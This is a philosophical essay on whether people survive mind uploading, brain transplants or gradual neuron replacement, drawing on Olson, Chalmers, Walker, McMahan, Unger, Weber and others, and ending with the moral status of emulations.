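The conclusion that we are animals follows from the premises, so anyone who denies it has to reject one of them. Few people would reject the first, because they would have to say that there are no human animals, perhaps on the grounds that the material world is an illusion.

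The second premise looks almost as safe. Olson points out that a dog can recognise its home and remember where it left its ball, and a human animal is surely no less intelligent. The animal in the armchair shares Ruth's working brain, so if it can't think, something must be stopping it. Descartes could have said that only an immaterial soul thinks, but most of Olson's present-day opponents believe that people are material things. They need another explanation, and Olson thinks they have no satisfying one.

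If the animal does think, someone who denies that Ruth is the animal has to reject the third premise and accept that two thinkers are sitting in the armchair. Olson finds this absurd and adds that Ruth could never find out which of the two she was. She might reason that she isn't the animal because she would go wherever her brain went. But the animal has the same brain, so it would reason the same way and wrongly conclude that it isn't the animal.

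Defenders of the constitution view accept something close to this. They compare a person and her animal to a statue and the lump of clay it consists of. Squashing the statue destroys it but not the lump, so they are two things in the same place. The comparison makes the idea of two thinkers less absurd. A five-kilo statue and its five-kilo lump don't weigh ten kilos together, and perhaps Ruth and her animal likewise share one thought instead of having two. The comparison helps less with Olson's other point. Constitutionalists could say that the word "I" always refers to the person, even when the animal says it. That would prevent Ruth from making a mistake, but it would also leave the animal with no way to think about itself, which is odd if it can think.

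The argument has another weakness, which constitutionalists don't need to use. Ruth's brain is in the armchair too. If the brain thinks, the third premise supports the claim that Ruth is a brain as much as the claim that she is an animal, and some philosophers believe that we are brains. Olson needs a reason to say that the whole animal thinks, rather than just its brain, and the three premises don't contain one.

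### When an organism ends

Animalists disagree about what keeps an animal in existence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one camp holds that an animal exists only as long as its life processes continue, including metabolism, breathing and circulation. On this view, Ruth ceased to exist when she died. The other camp thinks that an animal is a structure suited to life and can outlast its own death for a while, so the body in the morgue may still be Ruth. Neither camp would say that Ruth is in the computer, or that she is the woman with the regrown brain (case E), who is a different animal.

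The result for gradual replacement (case C) is more surprising. Olson imagines a man with a bullet lodged in his shoulder. The bullet is inside the animal but isn't part of it, because the animal's metabolism goes on around the bullet, not within it. Olson says the same about steel hips and electronic brain implants. As surgeons replace more of the patient, the animal shrinks rather than turning into a machine, and has more gadgets attached to it, until it can no longer keep itself alive. On this view, the robot left at the end is not the patient, even if it remembers the patient's childhood, because it never grew from an embryo.

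One can accept animalism but doubt this account of parts. A chip that controlled the patient's breathing would be far more involved in his life than a bullet is. Olson excludes prostheses because blood doesn't nourish them and the body doesn't repair them. But tooth enamel contains no living cells and can't repair itself, and it is presumably part of the animal. If some artificial parts can belong to an organism, the patient may survive longer than Olson allows. It would still be hard to call him an organism at month 100, when nothing in him metabolises.

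### Sending a person by telegraph

People who hope to upload themselves have to believe that a computer could be a person, or at least run one, and that one of us could become such a person. Olson argues in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that the second belief doesn't follow from the first, just as there might be gods even if none of us could become one.

His argument against the second belief is that we are things made of matter, which is why other people can see and touch us. Such a thing can replace all its matter over time, as Ruth did many times between childhood and old age, but not all at once. A builder can't get bricks to Australia by scanning them and asking a colleague there to download the file. Moving a material thing requires moving some of its matter, and the scan of Ruth moved only information. Her organism stayed in the laboratory, where the technicians destroyed it.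 The company's hardware can't be that organism, because it was never an embryo.

The argument doesn't depend on animalism. If Ruth was a brain, she was still a material thing, and slicing a brain doesn't move it into a computer. Brenner (2024), in *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, similarly doubts that copying someone's mental states could move anyone into a computer, whichever account of what we are is true.

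One theory of time does allow a material thing to jump. It holds that things have parts in time as well as in space, so Ruth's childhood was one part of her and her retirement was another. Its supporters usually add that any collection of parts, however scattered, makes up a further thing. If so, there is an object made up of Ruth until the scan and the computer afterwards. But there is also an object made up of Napoleon's life and the later years of the International Space Station, even though Napoleon didn't become the station. The existence of such an object is therefore no evidence that Ruth continues in the computer. The theory leaves open the original dispute over whether the part in the laboratory and the part in the computer belong to one person.

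### The brain transplant

Most philosophers who reject animalism do so because of an imaginary brain transplant. Suppose Ruth's illness had spared her brain, and instead of scanning it, surgeons had moved it into the skull of a younger woman, Carol, whose own brain had been destroyed in an accident. The patient wakes up, asks after Ruth's son and is shocked to see Carol's face in the mirror. Most people would say Ruth has a new body.

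The animal, however, is still on the first operating table with an empty head, since a detached brain is an organ, not an animal. If Ruth went with the brain, she has been separated from the animal. Nothing can be separated from itself, so she was never the animal, even before the operation.

Olson replies that Ruth did not go anywhere. He thinks a brain transplant, like a liver transplant, only moves an organ from one animal to another. On his view, Ruth stays behind as the donor, and the patient in Carol's body is Carol, who has received Ruth's brain and with it the false belief that she is Ruth.

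In Olson's version of the case, surgeons move only the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain that supports thought. The body left behind can go on breathing because it keeps its brainstem. That body is clearly a living animal, and it seems to be the same one as before the operation. If surgeons moved the whole brain, including the brainstem, someone might object that the animal went with it, since an animal might survive as just its control centre after losing everything else.

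This makes animalism consistent, but the result is still hard to believe. If surgeons told Ruth beforehand that one of the two patients would have a painful recovery, she would surely fear for the one with her brain, not for the unconscious body. An animalist can answer, following Derek Parfit, that identity need not be what matters in survival, so Ruth could have reason to fear a pain that somebody else will feel. This is a serious reply, but it means giving up the idea that her special concern is always for herself.

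The patient's conviction that she is Ruth is weaker evidence than it seems, because an emulation made by a harmless scan would also say it was Ruth, even while Ruth sat in the next room. The transplant is persuasive because Ruth's brain, the organ that did her thinking, was physically moved. So even if the case refutes animalism, it does not support the idea that a person can be transferred as data.

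### The psychological view

According to the main rival to animalism, people persist through psychological continuity. This view goes back to the English philosopher John Locke, who distinguished a person from a human animal, which he called a man. He defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times. He wanted to explain how God could resurrect people whose bodies had rotted and scattered. In his example, the soul of a prince enters the body of a cobbler with the prince's memories. Locke thought everyone would agree that the cobbler would then be the same person as the prince, and responsible for what the prince did, but not the same man.

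If psychological continuity is enough for a person to survive, and a scan is the right kind of cause for that continuity, Ruth's emulation is Ruth. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Mark Walker (2011) defends what he calls the equivalency thesis, that if a person can survive a move from one carbon body to another, she can also survive a move from a carbon body to a silicon one. He assumes for the sake of argument that computers can be conscious and that a scan can capture everything relevant, so the change of material doesn't matter.

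Walker's thesis is reasonable if both moves work in the same way. If the woman with the regrown brain is Ruth because she has Ruth's memories and character, it would be arbitrary to say that a conscious emulation made from the same scan is not Ruth. But a brain transplant also gives a person a new carbon body, and it moves the brain instead of copying it. Ruth might survive a transplant even if she couldn't survive as a file. Olson could accept Walker's thesis for scans, since he thinks copying a person into a new body fails for the same reason as copying her into a computer.

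Walker therefore has to show that someone could survive as a copy. In one of his cases, aliens tell you that within twelve hours you will have a severe stroke that destroys many of your memories and much of your intelligence. They can't prevent it, but they can make a perfect replica of you with healthy arteries, provided that only one of the two bodies survives. Most of the people Walker has asked would keep the replica. He stipulates that the choice is selfish and that you would rather live with the stroke than die, so he concludes that people who choose the replica must expect to survive as it.

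Perhaps they do, but it isn't easy to obey an instruction to be selfish. People care whether someone goes on loving their children, and this concern may affect their answer even when they are told to ignore it. Walker calls his survey of opinion on an earlier case extremely limited and informal, and he doesn't expect the stroke case to convince everyone who thinks survival requires the same body.

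In another case, scientists discover that every night, as people sleep, aliens vaporise their bodies and replace them with exact duplicates. If survival requires the same body, everyone alive that morning came into existence overnight. Walker thinks that almost everyone would carry on as before, still treating their children as their own and their driving licences as valid. He is probably right, but this wouldn't show that they had survived, because a duplicate with a parent's memories would love the children whether or not it was the parent.

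Walker also makes a practical argument. If the law treated a replica as a new person, a man could murder his enemy and step into a replicating machine, and the police would find only a replica who was legally innocent. A murderer who expected to survive the process would have little to deter him. Walker takes this as a reason for society to treat psychological continuity as survival. It is a good reason to hold replicas responsible for certain crimes, but a legislature can do that without deciding who survived, much as it can make a company liable for debts it took over from another.

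Walker ends up conceding a good deal to the animalist. He borrows the distinction between types and tokens, which the American philosopher Charles Peirce illustrated with the word "the". If "the" appears twenty times on a page, there are twenty tokens of one type. Walker thinks a person is likewise both a type, which can have many copies, and a token, which can't, so uploading preserves the type but destroys the token. He thinks the loss may be worth accepting for a much longer life or much greater abilities. An animalist could agree that something very like Ruth has survived, and both think that the particular individual who went into the scanner has not.

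### Faxes and novels

Jonah Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, uses the fax machine to explain why talk of uploading leads to types. A fax machine sends instructions for marking another sheet, and the original paper stays where it is. Uploading also transfers information, so a mind can be uploaded only if it is that information rather than the thing that stores it.

Goldwater concludes that a person could survive uploading only if she were like a novel, an abstract object that can exist in many places at once. If a novel's manuscript burns, the novel survives in any accurate copy, but a painting is lost when its canvas burns, even if good photographs of it remain.

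Goldwater thinks his argument rules out uploading on the usual theories of personal identity, including Locke's, because they all treat a mind as one particular thing. The psychological view seems more favourable to uploading only because "transferring a memory" is ambiguous. It can mean moving the original, as a brain transplant does and as the post office does with a letter, or making a copy elsewhere, as a scanner or fax machine does. Even if a person would survive a brain transplant, it doesn't follow that they would survive being scanned and copied. The argument doesn't apply to gradual replacement, because replacing the fibres of a sheet of paper one at a time is different from faxing it.

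Olson argues that people can't be abstract patterns. If they were, copying would pose no problem of identity, because two emulations of Ruth would be one Ruth in two places, like one novel on two shelves. His objection is that abstract patterns don't do anything and don't change. A row of chairs can become a circle, but the pattern "row" never becomes the pattern "circle". Ruth changed whenever she fell asleep, so she can't have been a pattern. At most she was a particular thing that had a pattern, and an organism already fits that description.

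Goldwater doesn't claim that minds are abstract, but offers a reply for those who do. Some abstract objects can change, since an author can revise a novel and not just one copy of it. They can also act indirectly through the things that embody them, much as Descartes could say that he was running although only his body ran.

The reply doesn't work well for pain. If the company runs two emulations of Ruth and one burns its simulated hand, a single Ruth would be in pain and free of pain at the same time. It is more natural to say that one emulation hurts and needs help. The individual emulations would then be the moral patients, whatever one says about Ruth. If Ruth were the only moral patient, the company could delete the injured emulation while it begged for its life, and say that nobody had died because the other was still running.

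### The argument from nondestructive uploading

Someone who is unsure whether people are organisms can still doubt that a scan preserves them. In the case of the harmless scanner (case B), BioDave gets up and goes home while DigiDave starts running on a computer. Chalmers uses the case to state an argument in two premises:

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not identical to Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not identical to Dave in destructive uploading either.
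3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.

The first premise is attractive because the man who got up from the scanner seems to be Dave, and DigiDave seems to be someone else, who may be thinking about different things by now. The second is attractive because the computer receives the same data whether or not the brain is destroyed. If the data don't make DigiDave the same person as Dave while the brain is intact, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could.

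Closest-continuer theorists reject the second premise. They hold that a person survives as whichever later being continues him most closely, if it is close enough. While BioDave exists, he is Dave's closest continuer. If the scanner destroys the brain, DigiDave is the closest continuer and is therefore Dave. Chalmers notes the drawback that Dave's survival then depends on facts outside DigiDave.

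Suppose the scanner finishes at noon, DigiDave starts running, and the technicians intend to destroy the brain. If they destroy it during the scan, Dave wakes up in the computer. If they are a minute late, BioDave is the closest continuer for that minute, and Dave dies when they destroy his brain. DigiDave is exactly the same in both cases. Whether someone has woken up or died doesn't seem to depend on events elsewhere in this way, even though a woman can become a widow because of an accident a thousand miles away.

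The theory has another problem if the laboratory runs the data on two computers at once. Neither emulation continues Dave more closely than the other, and he can't be both, because they are two and he is one. So he seems to die, although he would have survived if the second computer had failed to start. Olson asks how a second upload could destroy him when it has no effect on the first. He also asks why the intact body should take priority over the emulation when, on this theory, Dave can survive with no body at all. The only answer he can see is that this priority avoids an awkward result, which doesn't explain why the body should have it.

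Chalmers thinks an optimist does better to say that Dave divides. He compares this to an imaginary operation in which surgeons put the two hemispheres of a brain into separate bodies, and both patients wake up with the original's memories. It would be arbitrary to call only one of them the original. Parfit suggested that the original is identical to neither, but that what matters in survival is preserved in both. If the same is true of Dave, the argument's first premise is correct but harmless, because Dave has lost nothing he should care about even though DigiDave isn't identical to him.

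This reply works better for the hemisphere case than for the scanner case. Each of the two hemisphere patients gets half of a working brain, so they have equal claims to be the original person. In the scanner case, BioDave has the whole brain and DigiDave has a recording of it. If Dave divides, BioDave isn't strictly Dave either, even though the scanner did no more to him than an MRI machine would. Olson adds that aliens might be scanning his brain from space at this moment. If nobody can survive branching, he could then cease to exist mid-sentence, and neither the person who finished the sentence nor anyone else would notice.

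A defender can avoid that result by saying there were two people all along, who shared a body until the scan. But Olson has a test for any claim that both branches have what matters. He imagines kidnappers who scan him harmlessly and then let him choose whether they torture the man with his body or the computer person. If both have what matters, he should have no selfish reason to prefer either choice. He would much rather they tortured the computer person, though he admits his reaction could be mistaken.

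Copying is a problem even when there is only one emulation. Olson imagines that an Austrian society and a British society each own a copy of a scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Austrians want to bring Wittgenstein himself back to attract visitors, while the British think he has suffered enough and want to question a replica instead. If a scan can bring Wittgenstein back, both societies have to follow exactly the same procedure, and nothing they do could make one result the original and the other a replica.

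Together these cases make a stronger argument against survival by scanning than the thinking-animal argument does, because one can accept them without believing that Ruth would stay behind in a brain transplant. They don't settle the matter, and Chalmers himself leans towards optimism about destructive uploading, partly because of his views on gradual replacement, though he would hesitate before undergoing it.

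### One death and one newcomer

If animalism is true and Ruth was alive when the laboratory began, the procedure killed her. If the emulation can feel, the procedure also created a new moral patient, whose status doesn't depend on ever having been Ruth. If surgeons had instead left Ruth breathing without a cerebrum, her survival as an animal would not have been enough to preserve her own moral status.

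The scan could be a killing without being murder. Ruth was dying and agreed to it, so people who accept assisted dying may accept this too. But her consent is much weaker if the company told her she would wake up in the computer. A patient who consents to an operation because she expects to recover hasn't consented to being killed by it. The company should have told her that she might be agreeing to her own death, and that philosophers disagree about whether she was. This warning matters even more for a healthy customer of forty, who stands to lose decades of life instead of weeks. A laboratory that waits until a patient has died of natural causes before it starts cutting doesn't kill the patient.

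The new life doesn't cancel the death either. Parents who killed one child and then had another would not have made up for the killing, however happy the second child was. Nor does the death entitle the company to treat the emulation as it likes. By the animalist's own reasoning, a conscious emulation is somebody other than the woman who died, so deleting it later to save on hardware would be a second killing rather than the disposal of her remains.

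## How much of the organic brain must remain

Animalists think Ruth died in the laboratory because her organism died there. Many people who think she would have survived a brain transplant into Carol's skull would agree that she died, but they would say it was because the technicians sliced up her brain. Anyone with this view has to say how much of a brain a person needs, and whether all of it has to be alive.

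### McMahan and Unger

The philosopher Jeff McMahan defends a view of this kind in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He thinks each of us is an embodied mind, a being whose capacity for consciousness comes from certain parts of the brain. DeGrazia's *Identity, Killing, and the Boundaries of Our Existence* (2003) quotes his criterion that a person survives through the "existence and functioning, in nonbranching form, of enough of the same brain" to support consciousness or some other mental activity.

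The brain must therefore still exist, work, and not have divided into two minds, but a person can survive the loss of memory and character. Ruth would have survived severe dementia, because she could still have felt things, but not a permanent vegetative state, even though her body would have kept breathing.

McMahan answers Olson's argument about the animal in the armchair by saying that Ruth was part of the animal. The animal thinks only because one part of it does, just as a car makes a noise only because its horn does. DeGrazia, who prefers animalism, doubts that McMahan can say what this part is. It can't simply be the brain, because a corpse still has a brain even though, on McMahan's view, the person no longer exists. If it is the *working* brain, Ruth's skull seems to have held two things, a brain and a working brain, which is hard to believe. This is a fair objection to McMahan's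 account of what a person is, but he could still be right about when a person is gone, in the way that people could tell a fire had gone out long before anyone knew what fire was.

McMahan treats self-concern separately. He thinks a person has less reason to care about her own future the less her later mind is connected to her present one. Ruth would have existed throughout a long dementia, but before it began she would have had less self-interested reason to care about its last years than about the following week.

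He also thinks this kind of concern requires physical continuity. *Physical Continuity, Self and the Future* (2013) disputes that by revisiting a 1970 paper by the English philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams imagined hearing that someone would torture him the next day, after wiping his memories and giving him another man's. He thought he would still be afraid, and most readers feel the same. The example is good evidence that fear for oneself can outlast one's memories, but because Williams keeps his brain throughout, it doesn't support the claim that such fear requires the same brain.

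Peter Unger, a philosopher at New York University, reached a similar position by another route. In *Précis of Identity, consciousness and value*, Unger (1990) calls his account "psychologically aimed" and "physically based". He holds that a person survives only if one physically continuous brain sustains their core psychology throughout. This core is roughly the basic capacities to have experiences, reason a little and form simple intentions, which Ruth shared with almost everyone. Her memories of the wedding and her way of explaining fractions were distinctive of her, but she could have survived losing them. On Unger's view, a scan copies what was distinctive about Ruth but breaks the physical continuity she needed to survive.

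In *The Survival of the Sentient*, Unger (2000) offers a test of who people believe they will be. Suppose a surgeon is about to replace your heart with a plastic pump. You can accept considerable pain now, or let the person who wakes up afterwards suffer far worse pain. If you are choosing purely for your own sake, you will take the pain now, so you must believe the person with the plastic heart will be you. Unger then imagines that you and an exact twin exchange brains. You would take the pain to spare the person who gets your brain, but not to spare the person with your old body and your twin's brain. He thinks the same test works for a dog, if the owner chooses for the dog's sake.

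The test gives a fairly clear answer for gradual replacement (case C). If Dave believed that the man at month 100 could feel pain, he would probably accept some pain now to spare that man something much worse. But the test may measure more than self-interest. Unger discusses a case in which surgeons divide a brain into two equally good halves. He says that neither of the resulting people is you, and that any special concern for them is a small, natural extension of concern for yourself. A critic could say the same about Dave's concern for the man at month 100.

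On both accounts, a person can keep her identity with an artificial heart, or with no original body below the neck. Whether she can keep it with artificial parts in her brain depends on what counts as the same brain, and neither "the same brain" nor "physically continuous" refers to living tissue. On a strict reading, only the original organ counts, so enough living tissue must remain to support a mind by itself. On a lenient reading, a chip that has taken over a neuron's work becomes part of the brain, much as a new molecule does. The lenient reading fits the purpose of the requirement better. McMahan and Unger want a single thing to sustain the mind, so as to rule out copies, and a slowly altered brain could be a single thing whatever its parts are made of. But "brain" is the name of an organ, and people who take that literally will not accept a set of chips as one.

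### One per cent a month

The strict reading comes under pressure from the version of gradual replacement in which surgeons exchange 1% of Dave's brain for silicon each month. Chalmers assumes that Dave stays conscious in the same way throughout, and the argument about identity is then short:

1. After each month's replacement, the patient is the same person as he was the month before.
2. If that is true of every month, the patient at month 100 is Dave.
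3. So the patient at month 100 is Dave.

The second premise relies only on the logic of identity. If Dave is the man at month 1, and the man at month 1 is the man at month 2, then Dave is the man at month 2, and so on up to 100. The first premise is plausible because 1% is so little. Someone who rejects it has to say that one of the operations kills Dave. Chalmers would then divide that operation into smaller ones, down to single neurons, until the critic has to say that losing one neuron can kill a man. Healthy people lose neurons too, so on the critic's view any of us might already have died that way without noticing.

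A critic can avoid naming the month in which Dave dies by treating survival as a matter of degree. Dave at month 30 might be 70% the original man, and at month 100 none of him would be left. Or the critic can say that survival is sometimes indeterminate, just as it is indeterminate how many grains make a heap. Dave would definitely exist at month 1 and definitely not at month 100, but there might be no answer to whether he exists at month 50.

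Chalmers finds both replies counterintuitive, but his better objection is that neither explains why Dave would die at all. A slow death and survival would look the same from outside and, on Chalmers's assumptions, would feel the same to Dave. If Dave is dying because his brain is losing its original matter, then so is everyone else, since the matter in an ordinary brain also changes over the years.

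This comparison is partly right, because Ruth survives as new matter replaces old in her brain. But a living neuron takes in molecules of the same kinds as those it loses, and the cell itself puts them to use. A surgeon who installs a chip removes the cell. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a person can survive a change in the *kind* of part, which is impossible on the strict reading.

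In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Weir (2024) thinks he could survive having 1% of his brain replaced by Lego, since people survive head injuries of about that size, but it doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Chips, unlike Lego, do the work of the neurons they replace, but Weir says this helps only if doing the same work is enough to preserve identity, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

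He is right that surviving the first operation doesn't guarantee surviving the ninetieth. But with Lego it is obvious what goes wrong, because the patient stops talking, then thinking, then breathing. With chips, anyone who believes in a fatal stretch between month 1 and month 100 has to locate it even though the patient can still do a crossword throughout. They could point to the shrinking amount of living tissue, but then they need a reason to think that identity depends on living tissue.

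Chalmers also argues from the stream of consciousness. Replacing a few neurons doesn't interrupt the stream, so each operation leaves it intact. He concludes that a single stream runs from start to finish, and that a single stream belongs to a single person. Weir reports an objection by the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, that there might be experience at every moment without all of it belonging to Dave. The early experiences could be his, and the later ones could belong to a new mind that had gradually taken his place. The chips' performance doesn't rule this out. But it is hard to say what the takeover would consist of if nobody could notice it and it left no trace in memory.

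The table shows what the main views imply about the patient as more of his brain becomes artificial. It assumes, with Chalmers, that the chips support consciousness.

| Is he still Dave? | 1% replaced | 50% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animalism, if the rest of his body stays alive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Animalism, if surgeons replace his whole body at the same rate | Yes | Yes, if what is left is still a living organism | Almost certainly not | No |
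| Brain-based view, strict reading | Yes | Yes, if the living half could support a mind alone | Almost certainly not | No |
| Brain-based view, lenient reading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Psychological view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The top row may look wrong, since animalists are supposed to care about biology. But most of them think a human animal can survive without its upper brain, and an animal with an artificial brain can go on breathing and digesting. (An animalist who thinks the brainstem is essential would answer differently once the surgeons reached it.)

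When 50% of the brain is replaced, it matters a great deal which half. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy, and nobody doubts that the patient survives. A patient who lost every second neuron would probably have no working brain tissue except what the chips kept working. So the strict reading can lead to different conclusions about two patients with equal amounts of living brain.

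### Does speed matter?

Chalmers asks why Dave, if he can survive a hundred months of replacement, couldn't survive the same operations in a few hours, a few seconds or all at once. Many people would accept the slow procedure but refuse both the instant one and a scan that destroys the brain. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that this combination makes no sense. Both have worked for organisations that promote brain preservation or emulation, but that doesn't affect whether their argument is sound.

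They first suppose that scanning and gradual replacement produce brains that are identical down to the last atom. Instead of running a program on an ordinary computer, the laboratory uses the scan to build a brain out of artificial neurons. Then they compare scanning with instant replacement, in which devices like those in case C take over from all of Dave's neurons at once. The obvious difference is that the scanned brain starts up across the room, while the replacements are already in Dave's head.

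Even a replacement in the head sits between 10 and 100 microns from the neuron it replaces. Over billions of neurons, these distances add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. If distance mattered, there would have to be a cut-off beyond which Dave died, or a range over which he gradually became someone else, and Wiley and Koene think no one could defend either. They suspect that we see microns as safe and metres as dangerous only because of our own size.

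Wiley and Koene apply the same reasoning to speed. Even "gradual" replacement would be fast. The devices would have to replace 10,000 neurons a second to finish in 100 days, and a million a second to finish in a day. Even Chalmers's hundred months would require over 300 a second without a break. Anyone who thinks Dave survives gradual replacement but not an instant switch has to say that there is some speed above which he does not survive, although the brain at the end is exactly the same. Wiley and Koene conclude that Dave survives either all of these procedures or none of them, and they prefer to say that he survives them all.

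This argument resembles the sorites paradox, in which removing grains from a heap one at a time seems to show that a single grain is a heap. Wiley and Koene reply that everyone agrees from the start that a heap differs from a single grain, whereas the dispute here is about whether slow and instant replacement differ at all. That defence is reasonable, but it makes the argument weaker than it first appears, because someone with an independent reason to think the two differ need not abandon that view just because the line between them is hard to draw.

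Weber argues in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that the speed of replacement may well matter for brains, because it matters for ordinary things. A tree survives losing its leaves and growing new ones, and a car survives years of repairs. But if a garage threw away every part of your car one day and assembled the same model from new parts the next, you would have a new car.

Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states bring about its later ones. A new part needs time to become part of the thing. Once it has, it helps bring about the thing's later states, and the surgeons can safely replace another. Weber illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as incorporated after three units of time. At one replacement per unit, only three parts are new at any time once the process is under way, so 97% of what causes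 the next state belongs to the old object. At five per unit the figure is 85%, and at ten it is 70%. If all the parts change at once, it is zero, and the old object no longer exists. He thinks the same is true of a scan, so Dave could survive gradual replacement but not scanning.

On Weber's model, Dave's survival would depend on how long a chip takes to become part of his brain, which nobody knows how to measure. Suppose it takes three months. On Chalmers's schedule of replacing 1% a month, the share of the brain that is either organic or already incorporated stays at 97%. At 1% a day, that share would drop to about 10% by day 90, and Dave might be dead. It is also unclear what a chip gains in those three months. If it does the neuron's work perfectly from the first second, waiting adds nothing that anyone could detect.

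The surgeons might also install the chips beside the neurons, let both share the work for a year, and then remove all the neurons in one afternoon. By Weber's definition, the chips would already be old parts, so Dave should survive. On this account, his survival depends on how well the chips have been integrated by then, not on how quickly the surgeons remove the neurons.

The comparison with cars has a weakness too. Chalmers discusses the ship of Theseus, whose planks are all replaced over the years, and says that whether it is still the same ship is partly a matter of how people choose to talk. An insurer needs some rule about when a repaired car becomes a new one, but it isn't obvious that such a rule could settle whether Dave wakes up. Weber's best answer is that he is relying on immanent causation, a real difference between the two procedures, and not on the rule. He is right that the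 difference is real, and this defeats the claim that no relevant difference exists, but it doesn't show that the difference decides whether Dave survives. Weber claims only that preferring the gradual method is reasonable, and he admits that at some speeds it may be indeterminate whether Dave survives.

A simpler reason for preferring the gradual method is that Dave can stay awake and feel himself remaining where he is. Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, argues that this feeling is poor evidence of survival. Children carried asleep from the car to bed wake up somewhere else as the same children. A virtual-reality headset can make someone who is awake feel that she has jumped to another place, or even into another body, and nobody thinks she has been replaced by a copy. A person can therefore survive without feeling continuously present, and having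 that feeling doesn't prove that she has survived.

### Whether survival is worth wanting

A different worry is that there may be no definite answer to whether someone survives. Weir imagines that surgeons are about to replace half of your brain with powerful silicon circuits. You know that someone will wake up with the remaining half and many of your memories, and you ask whether that person will be you. Most people feel that there must be a definite answer, and that you will either experience waking up or not.

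Weir, following Parfit, thinks this feeling belongs to a view on which identity is a further fact beyond the physical and psychological ones, perhaps about an indivisible soul. The alternative is that a person's survival is like a nation's. Historians can know everything that changed in England in 1066 and still disagree about whether it was the same nation afterwards, and nothing of substance depends on who is right. Parfit argued that if personal survival is like this, it doesn't matter in the way we suppose.

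Transhumanists, who want technology to free people from ageing and death, therefore face a dilemma. They want to live on because they want to be there *themselves*, which on Parfit's reasoning makes sense only if identity is a further fact. But they explain survival as a machine by saying that a person is just a pattern of memories and character. If identity is a further fact, copying that pattern does not guarantee that the person survives. If it isn't, their reason for wanting to be the one who wakes up no longer holds.

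One reply is that people who learn what survival consists of should start valuing that. The philosopher Ernest Sosa gives the example of someone who loves cubes but has never cared about solids with six square faces. When he learns they are the same thing, he should start caring about such solids, not stop loving cubes. Weir answers with the example of someone who treasures amethyst because she thinks it prevents drunkenness. When she learns it is only violet quartz, she can reasonably stop treasuring it.

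The amethyst comparison is apt if people value survival because they believe in something like a soul, but many don't seem to value it for that reason. A man who has never believed in souls still wants to live until his daughter's graduation, and reading Parfit is unlikely to change that. Weir says he would find little appeal in a successor who merely had his memories and plans, and would rather live on through children and philosophy articles. Others may find more appeal in such a successor if it could attend their daughter's graduation.

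The dilemma also gives no special support to keeping the organic brain. If survival consists only of continuities, that applies to Ruth, who keeps every neuron from Monday to Tuesday, as much as to Dave between months 99 and 100. Weir cautiously advises people to prefer changes that alter them as little as possible, because more drastic changes are riskier on either view. That is a sensible reason for Dave to go slowly or to keep some of his brain, but it concerns what he stands to lose and gives nobody a reason to care less about the man at month 100.

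### What the last living part does

Suppose the surgeons stop early (case D) and some of Dave's brain stays alive. The living part might help produce his experiences. It might carry his identity, so that without it he would be someone else. Or it might have only sentimental value, because it came from his original body. Removing it could affect Dave's moral status only if it changed what he can feel or want, so a part that only carries his identity or only has sentimental value makes no difference to that status.

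A working brainstem is the most serious candidate for producing experience. Unger notes that, as far as science can tell, the upper brain can't support consciousness without some interaction with the lower brain. If the surgeons removed Dave's brainstem without replacing it, he would probably never feel anything again, and he would lose whatever moral status depends on the ability to feel. But a brainstem isn't enough by itself. Olson's vegetative patient, whom Unger discusses, breathes and responds to light because the lower brain still works, but has no thoughts or experiences.

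If the surgeons replace Dave's brainstem with a chip that does the same job, he loses nothing as long as chips can support experience. Otherwise, he had probably lost nearly everything already, when they replaced his upper brain, and removing a brainstem that can't feel by itself takes little more away. However, Damasio ties the basic feeling of being someone to the brain's regulation of the body, which is largely done by the brainstem. Someone who agreed with him, and thought that only living tissue could regulate the body in the right way, might hold that a living brainstem keeps an otherwise artificial brain conscious. On that view, Dave's experience would end only when the surgeons replaced his brainstem. This is speculative, but it is a decent reason for them to leave the brainstem until last and to think hard before replacing it.

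McMahan would deny that a surviving brainstem is enough to preserve a person's identity, because consciousness is realised elsewhere in the brain. Some animalists would say it is enough, because the brainstem keeps the organism alive. In *The Metaphysics of Brain Death*, McMahan (1995) argues that the person and the organism are different things and need separate accounts of death. So if a patient lost his brainstem but remained conscious, a doctor could say that his organism had died and still owe him pain relief.

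Suppose instead that a better scanner had read Ruth's brain without slicing it, and that the company kept the brain frozen while the emulation ran. The frozen brain produces no experience. Chalmers thinks that if someone could revive it, Ruth herself would be back, as if she had woken from a long coma. By McMahan's criterion she doesn't exist in the meantime, because her brain isn't functioning, though he might allow that she could exist again. Weber's account is more favourable to her than one might expect. He thinks nobody could bring back a Michelangelo statue that had crumbled to dust, even by putting the dust back in place, but a frozen brain hasn't crumbled and is more like a stopped clock.

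Destroying the frozen brain wouldn't change the emulation's moral status, since the emulation no longer gets anything from it. Whether destroying it would wrong Ruth is harder to settle. If doctors could revive the brain, destroying it would be much like killing a patient under anaesthetic. Chalmers points out that nobody yet knows whether freezing preserves enough information for a revival. If the chemicals or the ice have done too much damage, the brain has only sentimental value, and her son may want to bury it. Until somebody finds out, the company may have two moral patients, one in the computer and one in the freezer, and the existence of one wouldn't excuse mistreating the other.

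A few idle neurons have no importance even on the strict reading of McMahan's criterion. Suppose that at month 100 the surgeons leave a thousand of Dave's old neurons alive, with their own supply of nutrients but no connection to the chips. These neurons contribute nothing to what Dave sees or thinks, and they are far too few to support a mind. At most, they might have sentimental value to him.

While Dave is reading, the pump that feeds his last pocket of neurons fails and they die. If his moral status depended on keeping some organic part of himself, he would now have lost that status, even though he could feel and want all the same things as before and would still mind if somebody burned his hand.

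## What a digitised person may claim and what may be lost

If BioDave and DigiDave can both feel pain, it is wrong to hurt either of them for fun. It doesn't follow that both have a right to live in Dave's house. Two hospital patients deserve equally good pain relief, but if one of them bought a car, the other has no claim to it.

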